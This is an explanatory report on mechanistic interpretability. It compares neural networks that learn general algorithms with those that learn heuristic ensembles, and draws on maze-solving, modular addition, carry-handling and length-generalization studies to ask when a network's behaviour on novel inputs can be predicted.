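# How predictably neural networks behave on novel inputs: general algorithms and heuristic ensembles compared

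## What separates a general algorithm from a heuristic ensemble?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. Two networks with the same training and test scores can still reach their answers differently. One may use a general algorithm, a single procedure that covers every case, while another uses a heuristic ensemble, many partial rules that each help with some cases. This difference may stay hidden until the inputs stop resembling the training examples, so it matters to anyone evaluating a network before using it.

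Most networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and passes a list of values for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and then a block of neurons, called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position. Each neuron is a single value that often rises when a particular pattern is present. After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The components that carry out one task form a circuit. Researchers find circuits largely by ablation, which means switching off a component, or replacing its activity with an average, and checking what the network can no longer do.

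### Two ways to add

In this report, a general algorithm is one procedure, implemented in a network's weights, that gives the answer for every input in a stated domain. Column addition, for example, is a procedure that needs only a table of the hundred sums of two digits and a rule for carrying. To find 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. The same table and rule are enough to add twenty-digit numbers.

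Someone with a good memory could work out 47 + 38 by combining two memorized rules. A number in the high forties plus a number in the high thirties comes to somewhere between 82 and 88, and a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 ends in 5. Neither rule gives the sum alone, but only 85 satisfies both. A heuristic ensemble consists of many such partial rules, each active on some inputs, whose contributions add up to the answer. In a neural network, each active rule raises the logits of certain answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total. Researchers often call this a "bag of heuristics", the phrase that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) applied to arithmetic in Llama3-8B and other language models.

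For 4,712 + 388, column addition works as before and gives 5,100. The last-digit rule still correctly gives a final 0. But the rule about forties and thirties doesn't apply, so unless another rule covers the low five thousands, 5,090 and 5,110 remain as plausible as the right answer.

### Why a test score does not decide between them

Training corrects a network's outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training examples incur the same penalty, whatever happens inside them. An in-distribution test, which draws its inputs from the same range and mix as the training data, detects a network that has merely memorised individual examples, but it can't distinguish two networks that agree over that whole range. Statisticians call the models that come within a small tolerance of the best achievable score the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible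 accounts of one event. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a trained network describes one arbitrary member of this set, and that another training run could produce an equally accurate network with different internals.

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of distinct numbers, usually 16 per list. The networks saw the same data in the same sequence and differed only in their random starting weights. When the researchers removed the second attention layer from the networks that sorted perfectly, some kept their full accuracy and the others dropped to roughly zero. In one batch of 100 networks, 26 relied on both attention layers and the rest on one.

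The groups also differed on scrambled runs of consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55. Networks that relied on a single attention layer could not sort these lists, although networks that relied on both layers could. The lists are no longer than the training lists and contain no unfamiliar numbers, but they are very rare. Only 113 of the roughly 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 16 numbers between 1 and 128 are consecutive runs. Training uses about 250 million lists in total, and a random test set would practically never include such a run. Neither mechanism is clearly a heuristic ensemble, so the experiment is evidence of how much a perfect score leaves undetermined, but it is little evidence about which kind of network is safer.

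The way training data is built can also create the gap. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies a task in which two lengths within each sequence are always equal during training, so a rule based on position gets every training example right. That rule fails on test sequences where the lengths differ. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, does not depend on the lengths being equal. The paper proves, for a simplified model and training procedure, that sufficiently diverse training data steers the transformer away from the shortcut, which is a reason to examine the data as well as the score.

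### Ways in which an input can be novel

An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in some respect. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, give the usual formal version. Let *h* be the network, ℓ a measure of how wrong its output is, and *D* a distribution of inputs *x* with correct answers *y*. The risk of *h* on *D* is its average error:

R_D(h) = E_(x,y)∼D [ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

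The network generalizes out-of-distribution if its risk on the new distribution stays comparable to its risk on the training distribution. What counts as comparable is a matter of judgement, and the formula does not specify how the new distribution differs from the training distribution. Four kinds of novelty matter most.

- The input is longer. In the definition that Hashemi and colleagues use, the individual numbers come from the familiar range but the sequences exceed any in training.
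- The input is larger in value. Sequence lengths stay the same while the numbers reach magnitudes that never occurred in training.
- The input has a different structure. Its parts are familiar, but they stand in a new order or combination.
- The input comes in a different context that has no bearing on the answer, as when the same sum appears inside a story about apples or after a remark about the weather.

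These kinds can overlap. A larger number is also a longer input for a network that reads numbers digit by digit, but it is only a new value for one that reads each number as a single token. Hashemi and colleagues add adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs given a small, bounded change to cause an error. These test the worst case among inputs close to the original, whereas the four kinds above usually concern typical cases.

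Structural novelty is perhaps the easiest kind to overlook, because nothing in the input looks strange. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports on networks trained on chains of bit operations, with one pair of operations held out each time. Accuracy on the combinations seen in training was 88 to 94 per cent in every case. On the missing pair, it ranged from 28.2 to 73.2 per cent across four case studies. The worst case involved a right shift, which discards the last bit of a number and so sends several inputs to the same output. According to the paper, the training examples then constrain the missing operation so loosely that an approximation fits them.

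### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who ask whether a network is predictable may want to know whether it will be right, which output it will give, or what its actions will lead to. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers whether people can predict when a network will be right, using the example of six imaginary systems that drive cars. All six have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. The performance of one depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and that of another on how thick the fog is, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can tell in advance whether to get in. For two of the systems, any pattern is complicated, if one exists at all, and the passenger has little beyond the average to go on. Predictability is different from reliability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature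 Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes that a failure can itself be predictable.

Predicting a network's output means saying what it will produce. An adder that drops every carry gives 75 for 47 + 38, and anyone who knows the defect can predict all its answers, including the wrong ones. When a task has only one correct answer, as a sum does, predicting that a network will succeed also means predicting its output. Most uses of language models allow more than one acceptable output, so a person may be confident that a network will write an acceptable speech without being able to predict a single sentence of it.

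The outcome of a system's actions can be easier to predict than the actions themselves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, or they could have played as well as it did, but they could expect it to steer games towards a win. The entry then describes RandomBlue, a hypothetical player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's next move. The observer would make the same forecast of either player's next move in a given position, but would expect different results over a whole game. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the observer missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Predicting the outcome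 this way requires knowing the program's goal, which Deep Blue's programmers had written in by hand.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

One objection to this distinction is that a heuristic ensemble is also an algorithm, because it is a finite, mechanical procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, considers a version of this objection, in which the full sequence of matrices that defines a neural network is a formal description of a computation and could be called the network's algorithm.

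*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data. It proposes that layers of such functions, each feeding into the next, are a useful model of everything a network computes. On this view, a network generalizes by combining learned heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Evidence of search or planning would not refute the view, because heuristics could implement those too. The post acknowledges its main weakness, which is that an unlimited bag of heuristics is consistent with any behaviour. The claim that people will be able to understand the decomposition is still testable, but it does not follow from the simplicity of the parts, since a processor is complex even though every logic gate in it is simple.

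A network that shifts letters along the alphabet might hold 26 small rules, such as "a becomes b", and apply them as many times as the task requires. Each rule is a heuristic by the post's definition, but together they form a procedure that covers every shift, so examining the parts can't distinguish a general algorithm from a heuristic ensemble. A more useful criterion is how short a description can predict the network's behaviour, and over what domain. A complete table of sums of two numbers with up to three digits has a million entries, while the instructions for column addition fit on a page. If the numbers can have up to six digits, the table needs a million times as many entries, but the instructions stay the same. A heuristic ensemble falls between these, because some of its rules, such as those about last digits, still apply to the larger numbers, while its rules about ranges need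 additions.

Seiller replies to the objection by limiting the algorithm's size relative to the program's. A program *P* has an *f*-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm *A* with size(*A*) ≤ *f*(size(*P*)), where *f*(*n*) grows more slowly than *n*. There are far fewer short descriptions than long programs, so the share of programs with such an algorithm tends to zero as programs grow. But this result covers all possible programs, and training does not pick weights at random, so it leaves open how many trained networks have a short description.

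Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, applied something close to the criterion. They translated small trained transformers into a simple programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, then pruned each program while it still behaved like the network. They accepted a program if it made the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Networks that stayed accurate on longer inputs often yielded short, readable programs, while extraction failed for the others. This result is suggestive, but the method relies on a simplification of the network's normalization step that tends to hold for the networks that generalize. A failed extraction could therefore be due to the method or to the absence of a short program.

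Description length is also a matter of degree. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) counts the free parameters that someone still needs to describe a network's behaviour after using everything they understand about its structure. Across 151 transformers, proofs about performance tended to be longer where that understanding was poorer. So the objection is right that general algorithms and heuristic ensembles differ in degree, but the degree can be measured, at least in small networks, and it directly affects how much work a prediction takes.

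A mechanism with a short description can still give wrong answers, as the adder without carries does. Simpler mechanisms also don't reliably do better on new inputs. In the sorting experiment by Gatmiry and colleagues, only the networks that used a single attention layer failed on longer lists, but in the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solutions generalized better.

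Real networks fall between these extremes and may contain both kinds of mechanism. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compared transformers with two ideal predictors, one that assumes each new problem repeats a training task and one that allows for any task in the wider family. The networks' behavior shifted between the two during training, and in some conditions they became good at unfamiliar tasks but later got worse at them. Even the more robust sorting networks usually divide the work, with the first attention layer mainly handling numbers that are close together and the second mainly handling wider gaps. Predicting how such a network will behave requires knowing which mechanism determines its output for a given input.

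## If we know the algorithm, can we predict what the network does?

If we know a network's algorithm, we can predict its output by running the algorithm as an ordinary program. This works only if the weights carry out the algorithm on that input, and a description that fits a network perfectly on familiar inputs may not fit on others. Several groups have looked for where the description stops fitting, using tasks simple enough to compare the network with the algorithm directly.

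One such task is solving mazes. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on 50,000 small mazes, each drawn as an image of 9×9 squares with the start and goal in colour. The correct output is a second image in which only the squares on the path are white. The networks were recurrent, meaning they apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation on a harder maze without more weights. Those trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes, and some solved more than 70 per cent when run for five extra repetitions.

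Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, examined two later networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, which other researchers had trained on the same 9×9 mazes. DT-Net keeps an internal state *u* and repeatedly updates it with a fixed function *T*, which also receives the maze *d* each time:

u_j = T(u_(j−1), d)

After the last repetition, some final layers turn the state into an image. PI-Net instead searches for a state that *T* leaves unchanged and produces its image from that. The training mazes contained no loops, so there was exactly one route between any two squares. The start always had only one open neighbour.

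### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's outputs resemble those of a known method called dead-end filling. *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, gives the rule. In each round, discard every square that has only one remaining neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal. Here is a maze of seven squares, with lines for the open passages:

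```
        E
        |
S - A - B - G
    |
    C - D
```

In the first round, D and E each have one neighbour, so the rule removes both. C then has only A as a neighbour, so the rule removes C in the second round. After that, A still has S and B as neighbours, B has A and G, and the rule exempts S and G, so nothing more changes. The remaining squares, S–A–B–G, are the solution. Given enough rounds, the rule works on a loop-free maze of any size, because every wrong turning ends in dead ends, and the rule removes each of them square by square back to the junction.

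Now suppose someone opens the wall between B and D. The method still removes E in the first round, but D then has two neighbours, B and C, and C has A and D. No other square qualifies for removal, so the method stops and leaves the whole ring A–B–D–C. The shortest route is still S–A–B–G, but the rule doesn't compare route lengths, so both ways round the ring stay open. A loop at the end of a side passage would remain for the same reason, along with the passage leading to it.

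### Where the algorithm gave the right prediction

If DT-Net uses dead-end filling, it should solve much larger mazes given enough repetitions and fail in a specific way on mazes with loops. Knutson and colleagues tested both predictions.

With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. The largest have about 120 times the area of the training mazes. With 100 mazes per size, the true failure rate at any one size could be as high as about 3 per cent, but the result is strong evidence that the network learned something that extends beyond its training sizes. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes and became less accurate above 59×59. Raising its repetitions from 1,000 to 3,000 made no difference.

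To create loops, the researchers opened each wall with a small probability, which they call the percolation value. DT-Net's accuracy dropped quickly as this value rose above zero, and running it for more than 30 repetitions did not help. Dead-end filling explains both results, since it leaves loops in the answer and stops changing the maze once the dead ends are gone. The researchers then wrote dead-end filling as a program and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. The outputs matched exactly in 98.8 per cent of cases, including cases in which both were wrong. Someone with the program could therefore have predicted nearly all of the network's wrong answers, square by square.

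PI-Net agreed with the program much less often. Its images usually looked like the output of dead-end filling with some segments of the path missing, so knowing the algorithm lets us predict their general appearance fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the exact output.

Even DT-Net, whose outputs match those of dead-end filling, behaves differently inside. When dead-end filling finishes, its representation of the maze stops changing. Knutson and colleagues followed DT-Net's internal state for 400 repetitions after the first 3,000 and found that it usually kept jumping between two values. It did so for 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and for all 100 at 39×39, although its answers were correct. PI-Net's state settled every time, including on large mazes that it got wrong, so settling did not indicate correctness in either network. Engineers often stop a recurrent network once its state has almost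 stopped changing, but DT-Net might never meet that condition.

*a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, another Alignment Forum post, identifies the same algorithm from a picture of a recurrent network's outputs after successive repetitions. Its author learned only later that the method already had a name. The post also notes that a loop-free maze has just one path, so the network only had to find a path. Nothing in the training data favoured finding the shortest path over removing dead ends.

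### The failure that the algorithm did not predict

Dead-end filling never discards the start square, so it solves a maze however many neighbours the start has. Knutson and colleagues tested networks on mazes that differed from the training mazes only in that the start could be anywhere, including on squares with several neighbours. On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94.

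The researchers saw no clear difference between the mazes that the networks solved and those that they failed. Some wrong answers were off by one or two pixels, while others lacked large parts of the path. However, accuracy fell steadily the more neighbours the start square had, and the mistakes were often in that square or right next to it. The failure rate was also about the same in larger mazes. A fault in the repeated rule would have more opportunities to cause an error in a large maze, so the stable rate suggests a fault confined to the area around the start, although no one has traced it in the weights. From these results, a person could estimate how often DT-Net will fail for a given number of neighbours, but not which mazes it will fail on or what the wrong images will look like.

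Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on more varied 9×9 mazes, some of them with loops, and tested them across many sizes and percolation values. Raising the training percolation from 0 to just 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because most of the test mazes contained loops and the new training data resembled them more closely. But the new networks did worse at extending to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their outputs to any algorithm. The original DT-Net is therefore easier to predict, even though it is right less often than the versions trained on varied mazes.

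The researchers found no algorithm, but the networks may still follow one that nobody has thought to compare them with. The study also covers only one task.

### Addition on a circle

The maze researchers inferred an algorithm mainly from outputs, whereas Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked from the weights of a small transformer that does modular addition. Addition modulo *p* gives the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Nanda and colleagues used *p* = 113 and trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It memorized these pairs early and reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

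The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The attention and MLP layers do this using the standard identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. The last step compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*, which gives *c* the logit

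logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where each α_k is a fixed weight. A cosine is at its largest, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens for every frequency at once when *c* equals a + b modulo 113.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. When *c* = 37, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. The network described in the paper uses five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the neighbouring answer, 38, would score about −2.

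A single frequency would separate the answers much less clearly. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with *k* = 14 alone, almost the same as the right answer, but −0.99 with *k* = 35. The waves all peak together only at the right answer, so adding them makes it stand out from the rest. The network thus sums several partial scores, as a heuristic ensemble does, but one formula describes those scores for every pair of numbers.

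Nanda and colleagues found that the formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the logits with the formula's values reduced the error on test pairs, which suggests that what the formula leaves out is mostly noise.

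The formula works for any whole numbers, but the network is limited to 113 of them because it has exactly 113 number tokens, each with its own learned position on the circles, and 113 possible answers. Nobody can enter 120 + 5, since there is no token for 120. If an engineer added one, its position would come from the new weights' initial values, and the rest of the mechanism wouldn't correct it. The frequencies are also multiples of 2π/113, so the same weights can't add modulo 100. The algorithm explains why the network's answers within its domain are right, but there are so few possible inputs that the researchers could confirm that they are right without it, by testing every pair left out of training.

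The algorithm one network learns also doesn't necessarily apply to another network trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings led to different circuits for modular addition, and that transformers used far fewer frequencies than simpler networks.

Researchers can also miss an algorithm because their method of analysis does not suit it. Earlier work found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a method of analysis suited to addition, and finds a few clear frequencies after ordering the numbers differently. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for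 example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. According to the paper, the network turns multiplication into addition in this way. Zero is not a power of the base, so this account does not cover products with zero.

### Carries in small addition networks

Ordinary addition has a far larger domain, in which some kinds of sum are rare. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. The network received about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it could not have memorized the answers.

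The model writes its answer from left to right, which makes addition harder because a carry from the right-hand end can change the first digit. For most digits of the answer, each of the three attention heads collects information from a different column. One head provides the sum of the two digits in the column itself, ignoring carries. Another indicates whether the next column to the right produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither. The last indicates whether the column after that produces a carry. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think that the MLP stores the right digit for each, but they did not confirm this by experiment.

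This mechanism can carry a 1 across one column that adds up to 9, as in 45 + 55, but not across two. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, and the carry starts in the units. The circuit for the thousands digit doesn't use any digits to the right of the tens, so it outputs 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez report that they predicted high error on such sums from their analysis and confirmed it in experiments. Unlike the trouble with the start square, these failures have a known cause, and anyone who understands the mechanism can list the affected sums without running the network.

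Predicting the exact wrong answer takes more detail than predicting that the network will fail. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that the one-layer network gives 0901 for 555 + 446, which should be 1001. The pseudocode in the original paper also gives a wrong answer, but it gives 0001, because it lets the carry cross the tens column. The later paper describes the network as using only column sums and simple carries, and that version does give 0901. The one-layer network is about 99 per cent accurate overall, so an ordinary test score would not reveal this weakness or its cause.

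Training on more long carries did not fix the one-layer network. Quirke and colleagues succeeded by also adding a second layer, or a third for networks that also subtract. They trained 46 networks, and 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million sums. These accurate networks treat a column that adds up to 9 as undecided and settle it using the columns to its right. In 555 + 446, the units produce a carry, which settles the tens and then the hundreds, so the answer starts with 1. All 27 of the accurate networks that handle addition use this sequence of steps. They differ in which attention heads carry out each step, how many spare copies there are and when the carry becomes available. Varied training data went with both high accuracy and a readable algorithm here, so the opposite result for mazes is not a general rule.

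Even in these networks, the researchers' map of the circuit had gaps. In one five-digit network, they kept the 48 components on the map and replaced the other 104 with averages. The network retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random components instead. When they ran the same test on a six-digit network that also subtracts, it retained only about half its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer and 37 per cent on those with a negative answer. The map lacked attention heads that duplicate one another's work. The usual search had missed them because it removes components one at a time, and removing any one of these heads has almost no effect. Restoring about ten components brought accuracy on subtraction back to at least 94 per cent. The researchers ran this test on only one trained copy of each network, but it shows that they can describe an algorithm's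 steps correctly without having found all the parts that carry them out.

The carry errors of some larger AI models look quite different. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studies a type of difficult carry, which it calls a close carry, and finds that some models' errors are consistent with an independent and equal probability *p* of a mistake at each one. The chance of getting *n* close carries right is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is 2 per cent, a sum with 15 close carries comes out right about 74 per cent of the time. This formula is useful for predicting the error rate, but unlike the analysis of the one-layer network, it can't predict which of two equally difficult sums will go wrong.

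### Putting a known algorithm into a network

In all these cases, the researchers had to work out the algorithm after training. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) started with a known algorithm and tried to put it into a language model. They wrote programs in RASP, the language Huang and colleagues translated trained networks into, and used a tool called Tracr to convert each program into the weights of a small transformer. They then trained GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model, to solve the same task as the program while representing the program's intermediate values in its own layers. For comparison, they trained another copy on the task alone.

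The three tasks were checking whether brackets balance, counting the letter x in a string of x's and y's, and adding numbers of up to three digits. On familiar inputs, the models with an injected program scored 99.9, 99.2 and 95.0 per cent. In the bracket task, disturbing the part of the model that held the program's values harmed performance more than disturbing other parts, so the model was using those values. Because the researchers had written the programs, they knew which unfamiliar inputs each compiled program could handle.

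| New inputs | Can the compiled program solve them? | Accuracy with injected program | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets: balanced string with the last one missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets: up to three times as long | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets: a new type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting: strings of x only | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting: every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
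| Counting: up to three times as long | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Addition: a carry through every digit | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition: four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition: decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The inputs a program could handle poorly predicted the inputs its model could handle. Replacing y with z does not affect the counting program, which only looks for x, but it cut the model's accuracy from 99.2 to 4.6 per cent. The bracket model, by contrast, did very well on longer strings and on a new type of bracket, though its program can handle neither. High scores are easier to reach on bracket questions than on the number tasks because the answers are yes or no, but guessing would not produce 98 per cent on a balanced mix of answers.

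The counting result shows that a model can use an algorithm's intermediate values on familiar inputs and still fail to follow the algorithm on new ones. These results do not show that a language model cannot follow an injected algorithm. The training rewarded GPT-2 for representing the right intermediate values, but did not force it to compute each value from the previous ones, as the program does. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that copying this causal structure might help. They also ran each experiment only once.

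A prediction about a new kind of input therefore needs the algorithm, the range of inputs it covers and evidence that the weights still follow it there. If measurements of the network's internals cannot supply that evidence, someone has to run the network on inputs of the new kind, though a few are sometimes enough. DT-Net failed on 28 per cent of the 9×9 mazes whose start squares were not restricted to dead ends, so a test on ten such mazes would have had about a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. The earlier studies of DT-Net and PI-Net had put the start at a dead end in both their training and test mazes. Knowing that the algorithm is dead-end filling gives a reason to vary the start square, because the start and the goal are the only exceptions to its rule.

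## When does a learned procedure work on longer inputs?

Longer inputs help test whether a network still follows its algorithm on unfamiliar inputs, because they come closest to being new in only one respect. In column addition, for example, longer numbers use the same rule and the same digits, and anyone can compute the right answer to check the network's output.

Even this test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length, because long inputs can contain structures that short ones can't. For example, a carry can't cross 45 columns in a 40-digit sum. Such a carry is also very rare in random 50-digit sums, because the digits in every column it crosses must add up to 9, and only 10 of the 100 possible pairs do.

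### Tasks with short programs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) asked why transformers work on inputs longer than those in training for some tasks and not for others. In one task, counting, the network is given two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to output 2, 3, 4, 5 and then a stop token. Each number up to 155 is a single token that occurs in training, but no training answer is longer than 50 tokens. The trained network made almost no errors on sequences of length 100.

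A simple procedure explains how this is possible. It finds the start marker and reads the two numbers after it. If there is no output yet, it writes the first number. Otherwise it checks whether the last number written equals the second number, stops if it does, and writes the last number's successor if it doesn't. Even if the successors come from a memorized list, the procedure works on longer sequences because the list covers every number in the domain and no step depends on the sequence's length.

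Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained on a task is likely to work on longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to compute the right next token at every length. A short program in a language called RASP-L must be able to do the same. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program gives the right answers in training and wrong ones elsewhere.

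RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, the transformer-like language from the previous sections. Its programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a step once for every token of a long input. They can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving the length to find the middle of the input.

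The researchers found short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token and copying a sequence with no repeated tokens. Networks trained on any of these four tasks also worked on longer inputs. For example, after training on sequences of up to 40 different tokens, they copied sequences of 50 perfectly. The researchers could not find simple programs for addition, for copying a sequence that uses only two distinct tokens, or for parity (deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is even or odd). Networks trained on these tasks did not work on longer inputs. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than any in training.

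The two copying tasks differ in how the network can find its place. If every token is different, an induction head can find the last written token in the original and copy the token after it. In a string such as "a a b a b", the token "a" has several successors, so the network has to keep track of its position instead.

The conjecture also led to correct predictions about what would happen when the researchers changed a task, which is better evidence than its fit to seven known results, since that fit alone is not very strong evidence. For addition, they put matching letters in front of the digits of both numbers, so that the network could pair them up without calculating positions. They also had it write the answer from right to left, so that each carry depended only on what it had just written. With these changes, addition has a short program. Most networks trained this way on sums longer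 than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order, which requires a longer program, failed on these sums as expected until the researchers included many more long carry chains in training. Writing out intermediate steps helped with parity but made networks worse at finding the most frequent token, because those steps needed a more complicated program than the answer did.

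One objection to the conjecture is that it confuses what a transformer can represent with what it will learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights would mix many computations together, so a short program need not be easy to learn. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the program's existence predicts performance, not that a trained network's weights resemble the program. The decompiling experiments described earlier are some evidence of a closer connection, since networks that handled longer inputs often yielded short programs. But failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and RASP-L lacks the full formal definition that such a proof would need.

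### A theorem about which tasks succeed

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the idea precise enough to prove both kinds of result. They used C-RASP, a language whose programs mainly count tokens and compare the counts. A program can also check tokens at a fixed distance back and use a position's place in a repeating cycle, such as odd or even. A C-RASP program for checking whether brackets balance needs only counts:

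```
opens(i)  = number of "(" up to position i
closes(i) = number of ")" up to position i
bad(i)    = closes(i) > opens(i)
accept if no position is bad and opens = closes at the end
```

The string ")(" has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but the program rejects it because position 1 has a closing parenthesis with no opening one before it. The program never refers to the string's length.

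The theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length *n*, the learner takes all the transformers that give the right output on every input of up to *n*/2 tokens and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. Complexity is a score that rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the size of the weights and the precision of the arithmetic. If a task has a C-RASP program, then for every *n* above some length N₀, the transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs of up to *n* tokens.

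The proof works because only finitely many algorithms fall below any given complexity. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include all these first mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. We can't tell from this argument how large N₀ is.

Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm of the required form exists for some tasks. If an input of 2N tokens is cut in half, what a transformer of this form computes on the second half can depend on the first only through a limited amount of information, at most a constant times the logarithm of N. Copying 1,000 random bits requires passing on all of them, but the limit is only about 10 times the constant. For a million bits, it is about 20 times the constant. The transformer therefore fails to copy arbitrary strings once they are long enough, and the same is true of ordinary addition.

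C-RASP also can't express some tasks that look trivial. One is to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b in a string of the letters a, b and e. A person would read backwards and stop at the first a or b. A C-RASP program can't do this, because that letter may be any distance back, and counts over the whole string don't preserve the order.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, they had found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other 4 have none. The networks worked on longer strings for the 13 languages and failed for the other 4, including the one with the letters a, b and e. The results on eight other tasks, such as sorting and copying, also followed the theory. However, they chose each network's size and training settings by searching until a combination did well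 on lengths below 100. The experiments therefore show which tasks some transformer can learn to do on longer inputs, but they are weaker evidence about what a typical training run will do.

Later work has kept this framework but pointed out its limits. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls it the most predictive known account of length generalization but says it has unsolved problems. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the framework's guarantees assume an idealized learner and hold only as training lengths keep increasing.

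### How long the training inputs must be

Someone preparing a network for use needs to know whether training on inputs of 50 tokens is enough, or whether it takes 5,000. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first bounds on the training length a transformer needs. Its condition for generalizing to longer inputs is that a shorter input can reproduce what happens inside the network on a longer one.

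Suppose a network reads strings of three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and its output depends on how much more common 0 is than 1. If an attention head averages over all the tokens, it computes the same average for a 3,000-token string with 1,800 zeros, 900 ones and 300 twos as for a 10-token string with 6 zeros, 3 ones and 1 two. The network gives both strings the same output, so if its output is correct for the short one, it is also correct for the long one.

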